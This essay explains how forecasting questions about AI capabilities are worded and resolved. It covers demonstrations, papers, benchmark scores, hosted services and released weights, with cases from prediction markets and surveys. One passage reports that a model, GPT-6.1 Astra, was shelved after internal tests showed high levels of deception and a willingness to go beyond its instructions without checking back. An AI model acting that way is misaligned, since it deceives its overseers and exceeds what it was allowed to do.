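# Demonstrations, released code or hosted services: what should settle a forecasting question about AI capabilities

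## How a forecasting question about AI is settled

A forecasting question is about a future event. People answer it with a probability, and somebody later settles it by checking what happened. Several public websites collect these questions on elections, prices, wars and artificial intelligence. Readers take the probabilities on the AI questions as estimates of how fast the technology is moving, so it matters exactly what has to happen for a question to be settled as yes.

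Someone in 2026 who wants to know whether AI will soon be able to check buildings for fire safety could ask, "Will an AI find every breach of the fire code in the drawings of a large hospital before January 1, 2028?" This is a binary question, so the answer is yes or no, and a forecaster gives a single probability of yes, such as 40%. The same person could instead ask a date question, "When will an AI first do this?" The answer is then a day, and a forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. If the event has not happened by the last date on offer, the answer is "later than that". A question on the forecasting website Metaculus about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster ended this way, as "> March 29, 2022".

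Either version needs resolution criteria, the written rule for which events settle, or "resolve", the question as yes or no. It also needs a resolution source, which is the page, organization or person treated as the authority on what happened, and a resolver, who applies the criteria and declares the answer. For the hospital question, the criteria might require a test on three named buildings, the source might be a fire-safety institute's report, and the resolver might be the website's staff.

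Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its staff follow the criteria even where the background notes on the same page conflict. Loose wording can leave a question with no answer. "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" had to close unanswered because its author had not defined ignition, which fusion researchers define differently for different methods. A question about whether an AI system can "find every breach" would also be ambiguous, because a system that flagged all forty real breaches and sixty false ones would succeed on one reading.

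The time zone of a deadline can change how a question is settled. On Metaculus, "before January 1, 2028" means before midnight at the start of that day in Coordinated Universal Time, unless the question's author chooses another time zone. Suppose a company in California opens its fire-safety service at 5 p.m. on December 31, 2027. That is 1 a.m. on January 1 in universal time, so the answer is no. If the deadline had been 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on December 31, the company would have met it with almost four hours to spare.

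Evidence can also arrive after the event. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of rulings on the betting site Polymarket, separates the deadline for an event from the deadline for the data that confirm it. A market on whether a magnitude 7.0 earthquake would strike before August 2025 could stay open until August 7, to give the US Geological Survey time to list an earthquake that struck close to the deadline. Markets on presidential executive orders were stricter. If the order had not appeared in the Federal Register by noon the next day, the answer was no, even if the president had signed it in time. For AI, the gap between the event and the evidence can be much longer. A paper from February 2028 may describe a test that the developer ran in November 2027, and if the question's deadline fell between those dates, only its criteria can settle whether the test counts.

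### Why a price can stand for a probability

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly and combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Prediction markets derive a probability from trading. A trader buys a share that pays $1 if the question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no. Someone who puts the chance of yes at *p* expects to receive *p* dollars per share, so their expected profit is *p* minus the price. In an example from Manifold, which uses play money, a share costs 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, so the buyer's expected profit is 10 cents. Traders who see such a gap buy shares, which pushes the price up. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can bet on no, and the price settles within the range of the traders' estimates.

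A prediction market's price may not equal its traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little theory supported the habit of reading prices as probabilities. In reply, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gave conditions under which the price equals the traders' mean belief, and showed that in a broad class of models the two are usually close. How close depends largely on how much traders dislike risk and how their beliefs are spread. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) provides further support, having compiled data from a range of markets and found their forecasts typically fairly accurate.

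Strictly, the contract's price is the probability that the resolver will declare yes under the written criteria. Traders could be certain that some company's model already reads hospital drawings perfectly, but if the contract requires a service open to the public and the company has no plan to offer one, the right price is still close to zero.

### How four platforms settle questions

On Metaculus, only the site's administrators resolve questions. If the named source has disappeared or is plainly in error, they may use an equivalent one, unless the criteria forbid it. Instead of yes or no, they can also resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. In both cases, the question closes and nobody's forecast earns a score, so this report uses "Annulled" for both from here on. For a few unusually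 important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide.

Manifold lets the person who created a market decide its outcome using their own judgement. This allows questions with no official source, such as whether the creator will enjoy something. Moderators overturn a creator's decision in exceptional cases. They can also cancel a market and return traders' mana, the site's play currency, which can't be converted into cash.

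Polymarket uses cryptocurrency and settles most of its questions without a ruling by an employee. Anyone may propose an answer by putting down a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands. A dispute opens a second round. A dispute in that round sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA's token, UMA being the outside system Polymarket relies on for rulings. A disputed question takes four to six days to settle. Once a question is settled, shares in the winning answer pay $1 each.

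Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Each contract names a "source agency", and the exchange determines the result from the contract's rules and information from that source, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Most markets settle within about three hours of the outcome, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, though staff may wait longer for official data, and trading sometimes continues while they wait. Under the exchange's January 2025 rulebook, a three-member Outcome Review Committee determines results that go to review.

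A website's staff, the person who thought of the question, a crowd of token holders or an exchange may make the final decision on how a question resolves. All of them start from the written criteria, and if a criterion tracks the wrong event, none of them can fix it without changing the question people thought they were answering.

### What counts as "an AI", and as doing it

Criteria for AI questions need some technical vocabulary. A *model* is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A *system* is the model plus everything its developer has built around it. A model multiplying two nine-digit numbers may get a digit wrong, while a system that gives the same model a calculator gets the right answer. The questions "Will a model do this unaided?" and "Will an AI system do this?" can therefore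 have different answers on the same day.

The software around the model is its *scaffold*. It can supply tools, allow repeated attempts or check the work. For the hospital, a scaffold might split the drawings by floor, pass each floor to the model separately and then check every fire door a second time. Without that help, the model might lose track partway through the drawings.

The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of producing a perfect list of breaches, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* lists is perfect is 1 − 0.8^*k*, which rises from 20% for one attempt to 67% for five and 89% for ten, even though the model is no better. A fire inspector who receives ten different lists and can't tell which is perfect may not consider the job done.

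A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. If inspectors have already marked the breaches in 200 sets of drawings, and a system gets 150 sets entirely right, it scores 75%. Benchmarks appeal to question writers because they yield a number. Orrery's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 60% on the FrontierMath* reproduces the terms of a real market on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The score had to come by the end of June 30, 2026, and the market relied on Epoch AI's own leaderboard for three of the benchmark's tiers. Studies outside the leaderboard did not count, and the terms gave a post from Epoch AI's own account as an example. Kalshi has likewise listed a contract on which company has the top-ranked model, with the benchmark site LiveBench as its source. A developer could not have settled either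 question by announcing its own score.

### From private use to open release

Suppose an invented company, Tarn, builds a model that can do the job in the fire-safety question. In February 2027 Tarn's engineers begin using it internally, without anyone outside the company knowing. In May, Tarn announces the result with a video of the system working through a hospital's plans. In August it publishes a paper with the method and test scores. In October it gives twenty architecture firms access under contract. In March 2028 it opens a hosted service, where anyone can make an account and send in drawings over the internet while the model stays on Tarn's computers. In January 2029 it releases the weights, so that others can download the model and run it on their own machines. It never publishes the training code, which would help others repeat the training from the beginning.

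Developers don't have to follow this order. A small laboratory may release a model's weights when it announces them and never run a service. Another company may open a service first and publish the paper a year later, or publish only advertising. A developer may also never take one of these steps, because the model costs too much to run for the public, seems too dangerous to release, or is replaced by a newer one first.

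Internal use is awkward to ask about because Tarn could confirm it and produce a yes, but a resolver would struggle to establish a no. Metaculus had this problem with a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million. A clear report could have shown that this had happened, but showing that it had not would have taken an absurd amount of research, so the site annulled the question. Its administrators hold that such a question should be annulled even if the event happens, since forecasters would otherwise learn that only a yes can ever count and raise their probabilities accordingly.

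Limited access raises a different problem, because "public" has no clear boundary. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, the template for the exchange's contracts on new AI models, sets one. The named company must release the named model "to the public" after the contract is issued and before a set date. Release to only some paying members counts, but a closed beta, a trial for selected testers, does not. Release to Tarn's twenty firms would therefore probably not count, while a launch for subscribers to its most expensive plan would. These contracts use the AI company itself as the source agency, which is reasonable for a question about a release date but much less so for one about whether the model works.

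Now put the original deadline, before January 1, 2028, against each event in Tarn's story.

| What the criteria require | When it happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | February 2027 | Yes, if Tarn reveals it |
| Public demonstration | May 2027 | Yes |
| Paper | August 2027 | Yes |
| Access for chosen firms | October 2027 | Yes |
| Hosted service for the public | March 2028 | No |
| Released weights | January 2029 | No |
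| Published training code | Never | No |

The technology is the same in every row, but the *evidence standard*, the kind of public evidence that the criteria demand, differs. The *release lag*, the time between the first public demonstration and the day when outsiders can use the service or download the model, varies with that standard. Tarn's lag was ten months for the service and twenty for the weights. A forecaster in 2026 could, without contradiction, have put 70% on a demonstration before the deadline, 35% on a public service and 5% on released weights. Real forecasters faced such a split over AI results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. "Will AI do X by date D?" is a different question for a demonstration, a public service and released weights, so a probability attached to it has no definite meaning until the question's author picks one.

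## Deciding which event the question should track

Four people might want a forecast about the fire-safety AI, each for a different decision. A hospital's head of security fears that an arsonist could use such a system to find where a fire would spread fastest, so she needs to know whether one exists anywhere, even on a developer's private computers. A university researcher about to spend three years on the problem wants to know whether somebody will show a solution first. The owner of an inspection company, who is deciding how many trainees to hire, needs to know when customers can use the system in place of an inspector. An official drafting rules against misuse needs to know when anyone will be able to download, run and alter the model, because the developer can then no longer shut out a dangerous user.

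In Tarn's story, almost two years separate the first of these events from the last, so a question writer has to decide what the forecast is for before choosing an evidence standard. One test is to imagine the question has resolved yes and ask what the reader would do next. If Tarn shows its video in May 2027 and the inspection company's owner still hires as many trainees as before because Tarn isn't selling anything yet, a demonstration was the wrong event for his question to track.

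### Capabilities that stay private

The head of security has good reason to care only about whether a model exists, because even before release its developer can use it, a thief can steal the weights, and a government can ask for access. A forecast about release also reflects business and safety decisions, so anyone who only wants to know how fast the technology is moving would have to separate out their effects.

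As with Tarn's internal use, a resolver may have no evidence to go on. Let *q* be the chance that the capability exists by the deadline, and *d* the chance that convincing evidence becomes public in time if it does. Ignoring false reports, the chance that the question resolves yes is *q* × *d*. If *q* is 60% and *d* is 50%, the right forecast is 30%. Suppose developers then make progress but become more secretive, so that *q* rises to 80% and *d* falls to 20%. The right forecast drops to 16%, and a reader who mistakes it for the chance that the capability exists will think the technology has stalled.

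A model has to exist before anyone can release it, so a forecast about release gives a minimum probability that the model exists. If the chance of a public service is 35%, the chance that the model exists is at least 35%, but the head of security still doesn't know how much higher it is.

Two events in 2026 show how much can remain hidden from the public. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not do so. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

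A question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra in October would have resolved no, even though the model existed and the company's researchers had been testing it. That answer would have reflected a safety decision and been a poor measure of the model's ability. People had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

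A resolver asked whether GPT-6.1 Astra could do a week of programming alone would have had little evidence to use, because an expected improvement is not a test result. OpenAI did not confirm even the cancellation until the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The period when a model exists only inside the company also matters in its own right to someone concerned with risk. Ray also reported that Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

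The second case began on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It gave no details. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but he would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made it.

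On December 5 the companies identified themselves in a joint statement. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement also links the findings to the NSA's warning, and therefore to the discovery that Whitehouse had confirmed.

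Suppose someone had asked in January 2026, "Will AI find a weakness in widely used cryptography before January 1, 2027?" If the criteria accepted a developer's announcement backed by a government agency, the answer would be yes. If they required a published method, the question would still be open, because no method has been published. If the deadline were October 1, 2026, the resolver couldn't tell whether even the looser criteria had been met in time, because the companies date the discoveries only to "recent months". Adding "without human help" would also make the question hard to resolve, since the companies don't explain how the researchers and the models divided the work. Whitehouse vouched for the discovery, but the evidence for the models' part in it is the companies' own statement.

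People responsible for security acted without waiting for a paper. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer "post-quantum" cryptography immediately, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Confirmation from an agency with access to the secret evidence was enough for these decisions, and a question about whether a capability exists can name such an agency as its resolution source. The question will still miss any capability that the developer and the government both want to keep secret, so a "no" means only that nobody has confirmed the capability.

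### Asking what a laboratory could build

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and avoided the problem of secrecy by asking what a laboratory could do if it chose to. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated when 39 tasks would become "feasible" for AI, including translating a newly found language and recognizing an object after seeing it once. A task is feasible, in the wording quoted by VentureBeat, when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year".

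The "feasible" wording helps people who study the pace of the technology. Suppose no company expects to make money from checking hospital drawings, so nobody builds a system to do it. A question about a demonstration will resolve no year after year, although a large laboratory might need only six months to build the system. Under the "feasible" wording, a respondent can answer with today's date, without having to guess what companies will find profitable, what they will keep secret or when they will hold a launch event.

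Scoring the answers is much harder. Suppose Tarn, one of the best-resourced laboratories, starts work in April 2026 and finishes in February 2027. Its success after ten months shows that the task was feasible by April 2026, but not whether it was already feasible in 2025, when nobody tried. If Tarn had instead given up after a year, that would have proved very little. A sceptic could argue that the task was not yet feasible, and someone else could reply that a better team would have managed it.

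A survey can tolerate this because nobody's money or score depends on the answer. The introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked respondents only for their current best guesses, given how uncertain the questions were. A prediction market, however, has to determine whom to pay. Its operator could ask a panel of experts to decide when a task became feasible, but traders would then be forecasting the panel's opinion, which may depend on which demonstrations the panel has seen.

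The surveys' broadest milestones also need careful reading. AI Impacts defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. This milestone can be reached before anyone has built the machines or lost a job to them. If an inspection company took the forecast date as the date its trainees would become redundant, it would leave out the time needed to build, sell and install the machines. The machines must also be cheaper than people, and Tarn's video might prove that the system can find every breach without showing whether it costs less than an inspector.

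### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes almost the opposite approach and predicts events that he can check. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He labeled some "by" a certain year, many more "no earlier than" a certain year, and others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He argued that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration, and for several capabilities he dated the laboratory demonstration and the product separately.

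| Capability | Laboratory demonstration | Product or deployment | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | Expensive product no earlier than 2030, affordable one no earlier than 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 | No earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration yet |
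| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids recognizable patterns | No earlier than 2023 | 2025 | His dates were too optimistic |

The conversational agent has the shortest gap because people already owned devices that could run it, such as the Amazon Echo. A home robot would need a factory, a supply chain and a price households could afford. The dates in the table are only lower limits ("no earlier than"), so the gaps between them don't forecast the release lag, and the real dates could be much closer together or further apart.

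Brooks (2026) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had held up pretty well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". In a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more predictions before their dates arrived. That left 19 open, none dated before 2030 and five marked "not in my lifetime". The seven included the package robot and a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He had predicted that neither would be in use before 2028, and he saw no prospect of either arriving in time to prove him wrong.

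The wording of the predictions makes this record look better than it is. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, and six of the seven predictions he settled in the update were of this kind. The seventh, that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, failed. He did better with a two-sided prediction from 2018, that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as having fulfilled it in 2023. The scorecard is good evidence that robots and driverless cars reached the public more slowly than their promoters promised, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict how long the wait will be.

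Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis shows why even a working public service can be the wrong event to track for some purposes. In 1987 a Munich team's van drove itself 20 kilometres along a public freeway, with people on board who kept their hands off the controls. Three decades later, Brooks did not count another demonstration as progress toward his milestones. He wanted viable businesses, and he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. The leading company, Google's Waymo, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

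Waymo's passengers ride without a driver, but staff elsewhere can look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars that met traffic lights that had gone out sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and stopped cars blocked intersections. Brooks uses a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for technology that looks like what companies promised but depends on people behind the scenes. For the prediction about 50 cities, he relaxed his rule and agreed to count services with remote helpers. The relaxed rule would suit a taxi driver worried about work, who loses the fare either way, but a researcher who wants to know whether a car can drive unaided would need the stricter one.

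In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that typical software takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and that hardware takes longer. His example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks dismissed the idea as the mistake of thinking that "this time is different".

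History alone can't settle that disagreement, and for many AI questions it doesn't need to. Linux was available to anyone with a suitable computer long before most companies relied on it. A developer can likewise open a hosted service to the public in a day, while hospitals take years to change how they inspect buildings. Someone forecasting jobs should therefore decide whether the question should track a service's launch or the number of inspections it carries out. When a launch is limited to chosen customers, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most businesses learn little about when they can buy the product.

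### Matching the event to the purpose

Tracking the wrong event can make a forecast too early or too late. The inspection company's owner would act too soon on a demonstration, and the head of security would act too late if she waited for a public service.

| What the forecast is for | Event to track | Error from choosing the wrong event |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and security | The capability exists anywhere, and a credible body with access to the evidence confirms it | Waiting for a public release gives a no while a developer, a thief or a government may already be using the system |
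| Research progress | A developer shows the result under stated conditions | Requiring a public service turns a safety decision or a business plan into apparent technical failure |
| Jobs and business | Customers can use the system at a stated price, or a stated share of them do | Accepting a demonstration gives a yes perhaps years before any employer can act on it |
| Spread and misuse | Anyone can download the model, run it and alter it | Accepting a hosted service gives a yes while the developer can still refuse users and withdraw the model |

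## Resolving on demonstrations and papers

A question about research progress should resolve when a developer first shows the result. But criteria that accept "a public demonstration" cover both a two-minute film and a proof that outsiders can check on their own computers.

Tarn, the invented company with the fire-safety system, could offer any of the following, listed roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

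| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What could be false while it looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | Whether the marked breaches on screen are real ones | Tarn filmed thirty hospitals and showed the best, or an engineer fixed mistakes between cuts |
| Self-reported score | How the number compares with other published numbers | The system had ten tries at each building, or had met the answers in training |
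| Paper with methods | Whether the test, as described, was a fair one | Tarn left out the runs that went badly |
| Score from an outside body | Who ran the test, and under which rules | The test questions had leaked, or the outside body's scaffold held the system back |
| Output that anyone can verify | The result itself | People did much of the work, or the run cost far more than Tarn admits |

The order is only rough. An honest paper is better evidence than an outside score on a benchmark whose answers have leaked.

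### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. It also asked about AI companies' revenue and how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people responded. Epoch AI's review of the survey compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

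| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults and requests from software projects | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a desktop computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |

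On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a solution that outperforms the reference scores above 1.

The forecasters did well, and on two benchmarks they were almost exactly right. However, each outcome is the best score that somebody had measured and published and that AI Digest had accepted, so forecasters had to predict whether those steps would happen as well as how capable the technology would be.

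### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 32% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, ran the same model and got less than half that score. Traders on Manifold argued over the gap in the comments on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market that copied the survey's question and used AI Digest as its resolution source.

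Both numbers can be correct. According to a trader called Bayesian, OpenAI used its own scaffold, let the model run Python code and gave it extra computing time, while Epoch AI used a plainer scaffold that followed a single line of work to an answer. Bayesian guessed that OpenAI's system also made dozens of attempts at a problem and compared them before submitting one answer.

Repeated attempts can help a lot even if the scaffold has no access to the answer key. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. If the scaffold runs the model a hundred times and submits the most common answer, it will nearly always be right. The system's chance of solving that problem rises from 40% to almost 100% without any improvement in the model, using about a hundred times as much compute.

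The survey's criteria already covered much of this. They allowed tools, scaffolds and other ways of getting better results from a model, provided that the system had no systematic unfair advantage over human mathematicians and cost no more than paying a person for the same work. They excluded pass@k because a mathematician has to commit to one answer.

A trader called bens nevertheless thought OpenAI's number should not count. Companies have strong incentives to inflate their scores, bens argued, for instance by publishing only the benchmarks they do well on. A score obtained under special conditions also can't be compared with anyone else's. It would be like an SAT score, from the American college entrance exam, earned with unlimited time, internet access and the best of ten attempts.

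Bayesian replied that keeping the best of ten sittings means grading all ten, and that it would be malpractice if OpenAI had done this without saying so. Bayesian was about 95% sure that the 32% was genuine. A scaffold that compares its own attempts is more like a student with five years to think. Bayesian thought the system's score was the relevant one because whole systems will do valuable work, and gave the gold-level results at the Mathematical Olympiad as another example.

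Bayesian had the better case under the criteria as written, because the criteria explicitly allow scaffolds. His case was weak on cost, since a score of 32% alone can't show that the run was cheaper than a mathematician. The objection from bens works better as an argument for asking a different question. A question meant to compare this year's models with last year's needs the same conditions for all of them, so its criteria should name Epoch AI's runs. But if the question is about the best that any system can do, ignoring what developers achieve with their own scaffolds would lose information.

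An earlier Manifold market had already resolved to "above 30%" because of OpenAI's announcement, and Bayesian accepted that this might have to be reversed if AI Digest refused the score. AI Digest had been cautious before, when OpenAI announced 24% for its larger model o3 in December 2024. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) listed that score as "unconfirmed" in *AI 2025 Forecasts* because they could only estimate the run's cost. AI Digest based the final answer on Epoch AI's runs, where the best score had reached 40.7% by the end of the year. That was well above 32%, so the answer no longer depended on whether OpenAI's score counted.

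The choice of source still changed how fast the year's progress looked. The survey gave respondents a starting score of about 25%, from OpenAI's tests of o3, but the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7%. The gain was about 16 points from the survey's starting score and 22 points using Epoch AI's results for both scores.

Even Epoch AI's scores require some trust in the developer. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions, except for a held-back set of 50 problems. Epoch AI can run an OpenAI model under its own conditions, but outside that set it has to trust that OpenAI did not train the model on the answers.

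### One attempt or five

AI Digest did reject one score, the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 software problems, each with tests that decide whether a fix works. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the figure was pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts passes, and they accept only pass@1, a single attempt. Working engineers don't usually have those tests, so they can't try five fixes and submit whichever one passes.

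A pass@5 score leaves the pass@1 score very uncertain. If o3 solved 71.7% of the problems every time and the rest never, its pass@1 would also be 71.7%. If all the problems were equally hard for it and its attempts were independent, its pass@1, *p*, would satisfy 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.717, which makes *p* about 22%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so its actual pass@1 was presumably between 22% and 71.7%. By May 2025 the best score that AI Digest accepted had reached 70%.

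The same survey accepted a RE-Bench score for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made 128 attempts at each problem. This is consistent because the two jobs differ. One RE-Bench problem is to make a piece of code run faster. An engineer can time each version and keep the fastest, and the survey's figures for human experts include a best of eight runs. Repeated attempts are fair only if a person doing the job could also tell which attempt had worked. The fire inspector with ten lists is in the same position as the software engineer.

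### Who runs the test, and who publishes

On Cybench, forecasters had to guess whether companies would publish their models' scores. A high score suggests that a model could help attackers, and many of the respondents who explained their forecasts expected companies to withhold such scores to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI's reviewer, working from a few dozen of these explanations, guesses that the median forecast was 20 points too low mainly for this reason and because respondents thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

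It was reasonable to fear that no score would be published, but a developer published the one that settled the question. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, notes that Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on only 39 of the 40 tasks and that it solved 32, or 82%. If the missing task counted as a failure, the score would be 80%. The survey specified the original 40 tasks, so a strict resolver could have used the lower number or rejected the result. The two-point difference hardly matters when the median forecast was 62%, but it would have decided a bet on "above 81%".

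Somebody also has to notice a published score. The survey listed 35% as the best result on Cybench so far. The US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about it while the survey was running.

Companies had the opposite incentive with SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic often puts it first when announcing a model, and Epoch AI reports that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Some respondents expected fast progress for that reason, and the median forecast was 7 points too high.

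The RE-Bench outcome depended on which models anyone had tested. Forecasters had to predict the best score on the benchmark's seven original problems. AI Digest resolved the question at 1.13, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI's reviewer points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might well have done better, but neither had a score. The median forecast of 1.1 therefore looks almost perfect but may have been too low. More generally, a question about the best performance by a certain date resolves to the best *published* performance, which is only a minimum for what the models could do.

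OSWorld changed while people were forecasting scores on it. An update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of them use live data from the web. The 24.5% at the start of the year and the 72.6% at the end are therefore scores on partly different tests. AI Digest also revised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its review. A question writer can avoid some of these problems by naming the version of the benchmark and a date after which the answer won't change.

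### What a paper adds

A single paper can change how a forecasting question resolves, as a famous early miss in AI forecasting shows. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best models then scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual result was 50.3%, from a paper about Google's Minerva model that appeared on the day of the deadline. Had Google posted the paper a day later, the question would have resolved far lower and the forecasts would have looked much better, though the model would have been the same.

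The paper explained that Minerva reached 50.3% when the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. With a single answer per problem, the model scored 33.6%. A resolver could see both numbers and decide which one the criteria meant, whereas the Manifold traders had to guess what OpenAI's scaffold had done to reach 32%. Google's researchers also changed the wording and numbers in some problems to test whether the model had memorized solutions.

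But Google never released Minerva. Outsiders could read about the test but couldn't give the model new problems, and they had to take Google's word for the scores. Minerva would not have counted for a question that required released weights. That would have been a serious error for someone tracking the pace of research, because the paper was the first public sign that forecasters had badly underestimated progress.

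A question that requires a paper also has to define what counts as one. A developer can post a PDF on its own website on the day of the announcement, while expert review of the same work at a journal may take a year or more. "Published in a paper" could mean either, so two forecasters who agree about the technology might still disagree about the date by a year.

### Output that proves itself

The best case for settling questions on demonstrations comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the proof itself, written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics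 in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A question that required a conventional paper would not have counted this result.

The proof runs to 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. By that evening, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of the proof's files had compiled without errors. Another checking program, written independently of Lean's own, had accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but others could repeat them without it.

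A program can accept a long file for the wrong reasons, so the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, checked four things before certifying the proof on November 21. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes them.

The checkers first needed a correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because with a slight mistake in the Lean version, the computer might have verified a valid proof of something much easier. They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had examined beforehand. Next, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. Two separate tools then compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. Last, several programs in different programming languages checked the raw steps. Two of these programs come with a mathematical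 proof that they can't accept an invalid proof. The programs worked on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have tampered with the result.

None of this required access to the model. The proof would still have passed if Anthropic had deleted Claude on November 19. For a question such as "Will someone prove the Riemann hypothesis with AI's help before 2027?", a hosted service or released weights would not add evidence that the proof is correct.

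However, the proof can't show who did the work. Lean's result is the same whether the model found the argument alone or a mathematician supplied the main idea. Alpöge says he was working with Claude, so resolving a question about whether an AI solved the problem unaided would depend on testimony, and probably also on how "unaided" is interpreted.

This became a public dispute over another proof. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to a problem about the motion of fluids in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a written account and a Lean version. An internal system had shown that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that up to 10,000 copies of the model worked together for about 88 hours, at a cost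 of millions of dollars.

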